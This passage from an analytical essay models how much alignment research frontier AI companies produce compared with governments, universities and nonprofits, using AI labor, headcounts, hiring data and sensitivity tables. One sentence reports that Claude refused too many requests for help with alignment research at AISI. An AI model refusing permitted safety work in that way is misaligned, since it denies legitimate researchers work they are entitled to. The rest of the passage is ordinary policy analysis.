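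Anthropic acknowledges this pressure, writing that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. A company might still keep its sign-offs out of self-interest, since a disaster would be expensive, and OpenAI held back training in July after its agents' attack. But that pause lasted weeks, and permanently limiting speed would be a much larger sacrifice.

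Outside scrutiny could make it harder to drop these steps quietly. Favaro and Wright write that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams, to verify its safety practices and report incidents. They could notice if human review had become a formality, but they could do nothing about a competitor that denied them access.

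## What the bottlenecks do to each sector's share

As AI takes over more of the work, some sectors gain more than others because they have far more AI labor per researcher. Tadepalli's formula for research capacity describes a single AI developer, but it also gives a rough estimate for a whole sector, treated as one large organization.

### An illustration with equal headcounts

Suppose the frontier companies have 500 alignment researchers, and governments, universities and nonprofits together have another 500. AI labor is equivalent to 200,000 researchers inside the companies and 10,000 outside. These numbers are invented, and the headcounts are equal so that any difference in output comes from AI labor. Under the compute-share model, the companies do 200,000/210,000, or 95%, of all alignment research.

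Now let AI be able to do 90% of the tasks ($\alpha = 0.9$), with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At that elasticity the formula simplifies to

$$R = \frac{1}{\frac{\alpha^2}{X} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{L}}$$

For the companies, this gives

$$R_{\text{in}} = \frac{1}{\frac{0.81}{200{,}000} + \frac{0.01}{500}} = \frac{1}{0.00000405 + 0.00002} \approx 41{,}600$$

and for everyone else

$$R_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{\frac{0.81}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.01}{500}} = \frac{1}{0.000081 + 0.00002} \approx 9{,}900$$

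The companies have 20 times the AI labor but produce only 4.2 times as much research, so their share is 81%. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Companies' share of research | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ near 0 | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ | 51% | 81% | 95% |
| $\sigma = 0.61$ | 55% | 88% | 95% |

In the last column, the outside sector has passed its threshold of 95.2%, so its capacity is the sum of its people and its AI labor, or 10,500. The companies' threshold is higher, at 99.75%, so they are still slightly short of people. This shortage hardly matters at $\sigma = 0.5$, but if tasks have to be done in fixed proportions, it limits the companies' capacity to 50,000 and leaves three quarters of their AI labor idle.

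The companies' share can range from 50% to 95% with the same people and chips. The compute-share model is badly wrong when people do half the work but almost exactly right when they do 1% of it, unless $\sigma$ is very low. Anthropic's ratings of its own work could mean a human-only share from under 10% to 74%, so the first two columns are probably closer to the present than the third.

### Where one more researcher adds most

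The formula implies that people matter most where agents are most plentiful. At $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the headcount elasticity is about 0.83 inside the companies and 0.20 outside. One more researcher adds about 69 units of research capacity inside and 3.9 outside, a ratio of about 18, because a new researcher inside puts a lot of idle AI labor to use.

Each sector is short of what the other has: researchers in the companies, and AI labor outside them. Doubling the companies' headcount would raise their output by 71%, while doubling their AI labor would raise it by 9%. In the outside sector, doubling headcount would raise output by 11%, and doubling AI labor would raise it by 67%. Moving 100 researchers into the companies would raise the two sectors' total output by about 12%. Moving 10,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labor from the companies to the outside sector would raise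 the total by the same amount, and would reduce the companies' own output by less than 1%.

The companies' job advertisements are consistent with this. In a 2025 post recruiting for its safety team, Google DeepMind called people "by far our biggest resource bottleneck" and listed its substantial compute among the reasons to join. Recruiters have a motive to tell applicants that they are needed, but a team short of chips would probably not have advertised its compute.

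The factor of 18 depends heavily on the assumptions. If AI can do only half the tasks, a researcher adds just 1.1 times as much inside the companies as outside them. With 90% of tasks automated but no substitution between tasks, both sectors have more agents than their people can use, so each new researcher adds ten units in either sector. The companies have a large advantage only when AI can do most of the work and can also make up for some of the shortage of people.

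### If people moved to where they add most

So far the headcounts have been fixed, but an employer can afford to pay far more than its rivals if a researcher produces 18 times as much there. If researchers moved to wherever they added most, they would stop moving only when one more person added the same amount in both sectors.

In this model, what a researcher adds depends only on how much AI labor there is per person. A researcher would therefore add the same amount in either sector if both had 210 researcher-equivalents of AI labor per person, which would put 952 of the 1,000 researchers in the companies and 48 outside. The companies would then do 95% of the research, the same share the compute-share model predicts, although people would still do a tenth of the tasks. Total output would be 40% higher than with equal headcounts.

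Most of the effect occurs even if only some researchers move. With 800 researchers inside the companies and 200 outside, the companies' share is already 89%, and another researcher still adds about four times as much inside as outside. A forecast that relies on today's headcounts to hold down the companies' share could therefore fail because people change jobs, even if the human-only share stays the same.

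This will happen only if companies are willing to pay for alignment research according to what it adds and researchers are willing to move. It isn't obvious that companies will pay that much, since most alignment research brings in no revenue.

### How many alignment researchers there are

The companies don't publish how many of their researchers and engineers work mainly on technical safety. The Future of Life Institute asked them for this number in a survey for its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, a report card on AI developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no figures. OpenAI's list included one team for automating alignment. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered "10+".

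Technical AI safety organizations had about 620 full-time staff in September 2025, according to a public tally. About 90 worked at frontier companies (40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta), 50 in government (nearly all at the UK's AISI), 130 at universities and 350 at nonprofits and small companies.

The tally is rough. It covers evaluation and security as well as alignment. It lists one nonprofit twice and leaves out many Chinese groups, along with academics who do such work but call it something else. It lists 10 people at one university center, but a member of that center put the true number at about 18.

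The figure for the companies is probably the least reliable. Olson (2026) estimated in a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, that about 370 people work on the safety of these companies' models. OpenAI reportedly has roughly 200 safety staff and xAI two or three. "Safety" can include policy staff and content moderators, so 370 is probably too high for alignment research, though 90 is probably too low.

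With the outside sector at 530 people and AI labor as before, the calculation at $\sigma = 0.5$ gives the following results.

| Company researchers | Share of all researchers | Share of research if AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15% | 15% | 46% | 94% |
| 370 | 41% | 42% | 76% | 95% |

On the low count, with 90% of tasks automated, the companies would have 95% of the AI labor but produce less than half of the research. On the high count, they would produce three quarters. Uncertainty about who counts as an alignment researcher therefore changes the companies' share of the research by 30 percentage points in the middle column and hardly at all in the last.

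The outside sector also contains more than one organization. The next table uses the high count for the companies and divides the outside AI labor among the other three sectors. The division is a guess, meant to reflect that a government institute can buy far more compute per person than a university group.

| Sector | Researchers | AI labor (assumed) | Share by compute | Share of research | Added by one more researcher |
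|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier companies | 370 | 200,000 | 95.2% | 79.7% | 76 |
| Governments | 50 | 5,000 | 2.4% | 6.8% | 30 |
| Universities | 130 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 2.8% | 1 |
| Nonprofits and small companies | 350 | 4,000 | 1.9% | 10.7% | 1.5 |

All three outside sectors have a larger share than their compute alone would suggest. Universities still contribute little, because they have fewer than eight researcher-equivalents of AI labor per person, which puts them past their threshold. One more hire would add one researcher's worth of work at a university and thirty at a government institute. On these assumptions, universities mostly need compute, and governments have good reason to hire.

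### Do researchers follow compute?

The best data on moves between employers cover AI researchers in general. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 research and advanced-engineering staff at ten AI companies. Their number has grown by 23% a year since 2022, close to the 21% growth of the technical safety field in the September tally. Research and engineering staff grew much faster at a few companies, including Anthropic (about 152% a year) and OpenAI (97%), both from a small base. Anthropic hired 22 such people in 2025 for every one who left.

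Google DeepMind doesn't fit well with the idea that people follow compute. It can use Google's chips, yet its ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in 2023 to about 2 to 1 in 2026. Current and former staff told Nolan about low morale, rivals' cash offers and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Some also missed the open-ended research that DeepMind used to offer. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so most joined another company with a large supply of compute. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) also reports that companies struggle to keep top researchers even with enormous pay and vast computing resources.

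Whether researchers choose employers for compute or for money may not matter much for each sector's share, since the same companies have both. Nonprofits, universities and governments can't offer equity that might make an employee rich, so an alignment researcher who can choose freely among employers has a financial reason to join one of the companies, even without caring about compute.

Compute seems to matter for the work itself. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, tell applicants to Google DeepMind's AGI safety team that frontier models, inside information about how the company made them and plenty of compute allow research that would be hard to do elsewhere. But they add that the team often has ideas for projects that gain little from being done inside a company, and that it can be better for outsiders to do them. Many former members now work at Anthropic and OpenAI,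 and others at AISI, which suggests that researchers sometimes move away from the largest supplies of compute.

Alignment researchers may also care more than others about what an employer does with their work. When Jan Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, he criticized OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, according to Fortune (2025). Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) describes several departures, including that of Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a public letter of warning. Leike's move left the companies' total unchanged, and a few resignations can't offset hiring on Anthropic's scale. But these departures suggest that some researchers would turn down even a very large offer, so a drift towards the companies would probably stop well before 95%.

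Other obstacles slow the drift without stopping it. Fortune reported that Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, which delay moves between companies. Farquhar and Shah write that hiring for DeepMind's safety team usually takes at least a couple of months. According to interviews by MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, some large organizations could have taken on more people but had no approved positions for them. A company can leave a very productive position unfilled if nobody with a budget is responsible for filling it.

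The companies can also add alignment researchers by reassigning their own staff. If the ten companies in Zeki's data moved 2% of their research and engineering staff to alignment, they would add about 420 people, more than the high count of everyone in safety roles there now. OpenAI has already done this on a smaller scale this year. If the reassigned staff were as productive as those already working on alignment, which is doubtful at first, the companies' share of research would rise from 76% to 86%.

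Slower growth would produce a similar change within a few years. Suppose the companies' alignment teams grew by 50% a year from 370 people, while the outside sector kept growing at 21%. After two years the companies would employ just over half of all alignment researchers, and if AI labor stayed the same, their share of research would be 85%. This evidence doesn't directly measure the movement of alignment researchers, so although it makes a shift towards the companies likely, it gives little indication of how fast that shift would be.

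### Training senior researchers

All these calculations treat researchers as interchangeable, but few people in alignment think they are. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders across the field, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise others, even where there was money to hire. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the mentoring suffers, so organizations look for people who need almost no supervision.

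The field has plenty of applicants. AI safety research fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, several times the 620 staff in the September tally. If a third of those staff were senior and each could mentor two people, the field could mentor about 400 people.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how fast the senior group could grow. Let each senior researcher mentor $m$ juniors at a time for $T$ years, after which a fraction $f$ can lead research themselves. If nobody leaves, the number of senior researchers grows each year by

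$$\frac{m f}{T}$$

If each senior researcher mentors two juniors for four years and half of the juniors succeed, the group grows 25% a year and doubles in about three years. These numbers are guesses, but even twice that rate would be slow compared with the growth of AI labor. If half of the senior researchers moved to employers where they mentored only one junior each, growth would fall from 25% to 19%. A nonprofit that loses a senior researcher to a company loses that person's research and also its capacity to train a replacement.

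AI may make the shortage worse for a while. MATS Research heard that experienced engineers get far more out of coding agents than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code without noticing. Employers expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people for technical execution and more people who can set directions and judge AI-generated work. But many researchers have learned to judge their own ideas by executing other people's. If agents take over the junior work, organizations may have to pay for training that used to happen on the job.

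Companies have already adapted their hiring. Farquhar and Shah want to know how productive an applicant is with strong coding agents, and they expect most people who refuse to use them to fail the engineering interviews. Independence is harder to test. Some organizations told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

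Senior people are probably the scarce input on human-only tasks, so an $L$ smaller than total headcount would be more realistic. Dividing both sectors' headcounts by three, with AI labor unchanged, lowers the companies' share from 76% to 62%. The companies lose more because they already had more agents than their people could use. But if they hire most of the senior people, their share could be higher than the one calculated from total headcounts.

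### Access to the strongest models

The calculations above also assume that every sector has equally capable models, but companies can use their own models before releasing them. The base case for estimating the effect of this early access has 370 researchers inside the companies, 530 outside, the same AI labor as before, 90% of tasks automated and $\sigma = 0.5$. It gives the companies a 76% share.

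If the companies' internal models are one doubling of time horizon ahead, or a little over four months at the recent pace, Tadepalli's baseline calibration puts the companies' human-only share at 4% when the outside sector's is 10%. The companies' share then jumps to 92%, and giving everyone else the same models would lower it only to 91%. The outside sector has so little AI labor per person that being able to automate more tasks hardly helps it, while better models help the companies a lot by relieving their shortage of people.

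Access matters much more when the models are weaker. If AI can do 80% of the tasks inside the companies and 50% outside, the companies' share is 82%, compared with 56% if it can do 80% in both places. Early access to a model is therefore most valuable to outsiders while they still have more agents than their people can use. Later they need more AI labor, either from more chips or from models that do more work per chip.

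A sector can also be at a disadvantage even when it uses the same model as another. Africa reports that at AISI, Claude refused too many requests for help with alignment research. A company can run versions of its models that don't refuse, and OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it uses such versions in safety tests. Outside researchers who can't get these versions may be unable to automate some of the tasks alignment research requires, such as writing prompts that provoke bad behavior.

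### How much compute a company gives to alignment

Gan's reference scenario assigns 5% of a frontier company's compute to safety. This percentage is one of the most important numbers in the compute-share model, because it determines how much of a company's enormous compute supply counts. It matters little in the task model. Halving the companies' AI labor for alignment lowers their share of research from 76% to 74%, and doubling it raises their share to 77%. Only a very deep cut has a large effect, such as a cut to a tenth of the AI labor, which lowers their share to 60%.

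On these assumptions, a company that doubled its safety compute without hiring anyone would produce only about 7% more alignment research. The same 200,000 researcher-equivalents would do far more good in the outside sector, where adding just 10,000 would double AI labor, raise output by 68%, and lower the companies' share to 66%.

This result depends on the companies having too few people for their agents. If they used the extra compute for experiments instead, it could be worth much more.

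### Scarce experiments and work that only companies can do

When experiments are the bottleneck, a sector's output follows its experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu count the number of near-frontier experiments a firm can run as

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{tra}}}$$

where $K_{\text{res}}$ is research compute, $K_{\text{tra}}$ is the compute needed to train a frontier model, and $x$ measures how far researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, $x$ is 1,000. An outside group that can afford only 2% of a frontier training run could then do the equivalent of 20 frontier experiments.

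Better extrapolation from small experiments helps every sector equally, so it wouldn't change the shares while experiments remained scarce. But it could end the scarcity, and then people or AI labor would become the limit again. Anthropic's two studies gave mixed evidence on how well such extrapolation works in alignment.

Suppose experiments limit half of all alignment research, measured by value, and the companies have 95% of the chips needed to run them. If the companies produce 76% of the other half, their share of the whole is 86%.

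Some work also has to happen inside a company, however many chips outsiders have. MATS Research distinguishes safety research from putting the results into production, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't study this production work, and companies usually give it to engineers who already know their systems. If it made up a fifth of alignment research and the rest were divided among sectors as in the base case, the companies' share would be 81%.

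### Work that needs little compute

In theoretical work, by contrast, each sector's share would depend on how many suitable people it has. Someone trying to define deception precisely may need a few colleagues and a modest number of agents, and a thousand more agents would not help.

Africa expects AI to take over well-specified mathematical and theoretical work roughly 6 to 12 months later than comparable experimental work, and advises funders to expect people to remain essential there for longer. He also says that Google DeepMind has struggled to fill theoretical research positions. The companies' advantage in pay and compute may therefore be less useful in theoretical work.

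If 30% of alignment research depended only on people, and the frontier companies employed 41% of those people, as they do of all researchers, their share of alignment research would fall from 76% to 66%. It would fall further if theorists preferred to work elsewhere. However, 30% is a high estimate of how much of people's current work is of this kind. The September tally includes only about a dozen people at organizations devoted to theory, all outside the frontier companies. The size of the effect depends on whether their work is worth much more than their share of researchers, and no model of labor and compute can be used to determine that.

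### Which changes matter most

The table collects the main variations. Each row changes one thing in the base case.

| Change | Companies' share of research |
|---|---|
| None (base case) | 76% |
| AI can do 50% of tasks instead of 90% | 42% |
| AI can do 99% of tasks | 95% |
| No flexibility between tasks ($\sigma$ near 0) | 41% |
| More flexibility ($\sigma = 0.61$) | 86% |
| Companies have 90 researchers | 46% |
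| Companies have 740 researchers | 85% |
| Outside sector has 1,060 researchers | 74% |
| Companies halve their AI labor for alignment | 74% |
| Outside sector doubles its AI labor | 66% |
| Companies' models are one doubling ahead | 92% |
| Experiments limit half of all research | 86% |
| 30% of research needs people but little compute | 66% |

The share of tasks that AI can do has the largest effect on the companies' share, followed closely by $\sigma$ and the number of alignment researchers in the companies. Changing the companies' AI labor or the outside sector's headcount makes little difference, because the companies already have plenty of AI labor relative to their staff, and the outside sector has plenty of staff relative to its AI labor. Doubling the outside sector's AI labor reduces the companies' share more than doubling its staff does.

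The three most important numbers are also poorly known. Better measurements of automation might narrow down the share of tasks AI can do, and nobody has yet estimated $\sigma$ for research. The companies could settle the third by publishing how many people they employ on alignment.
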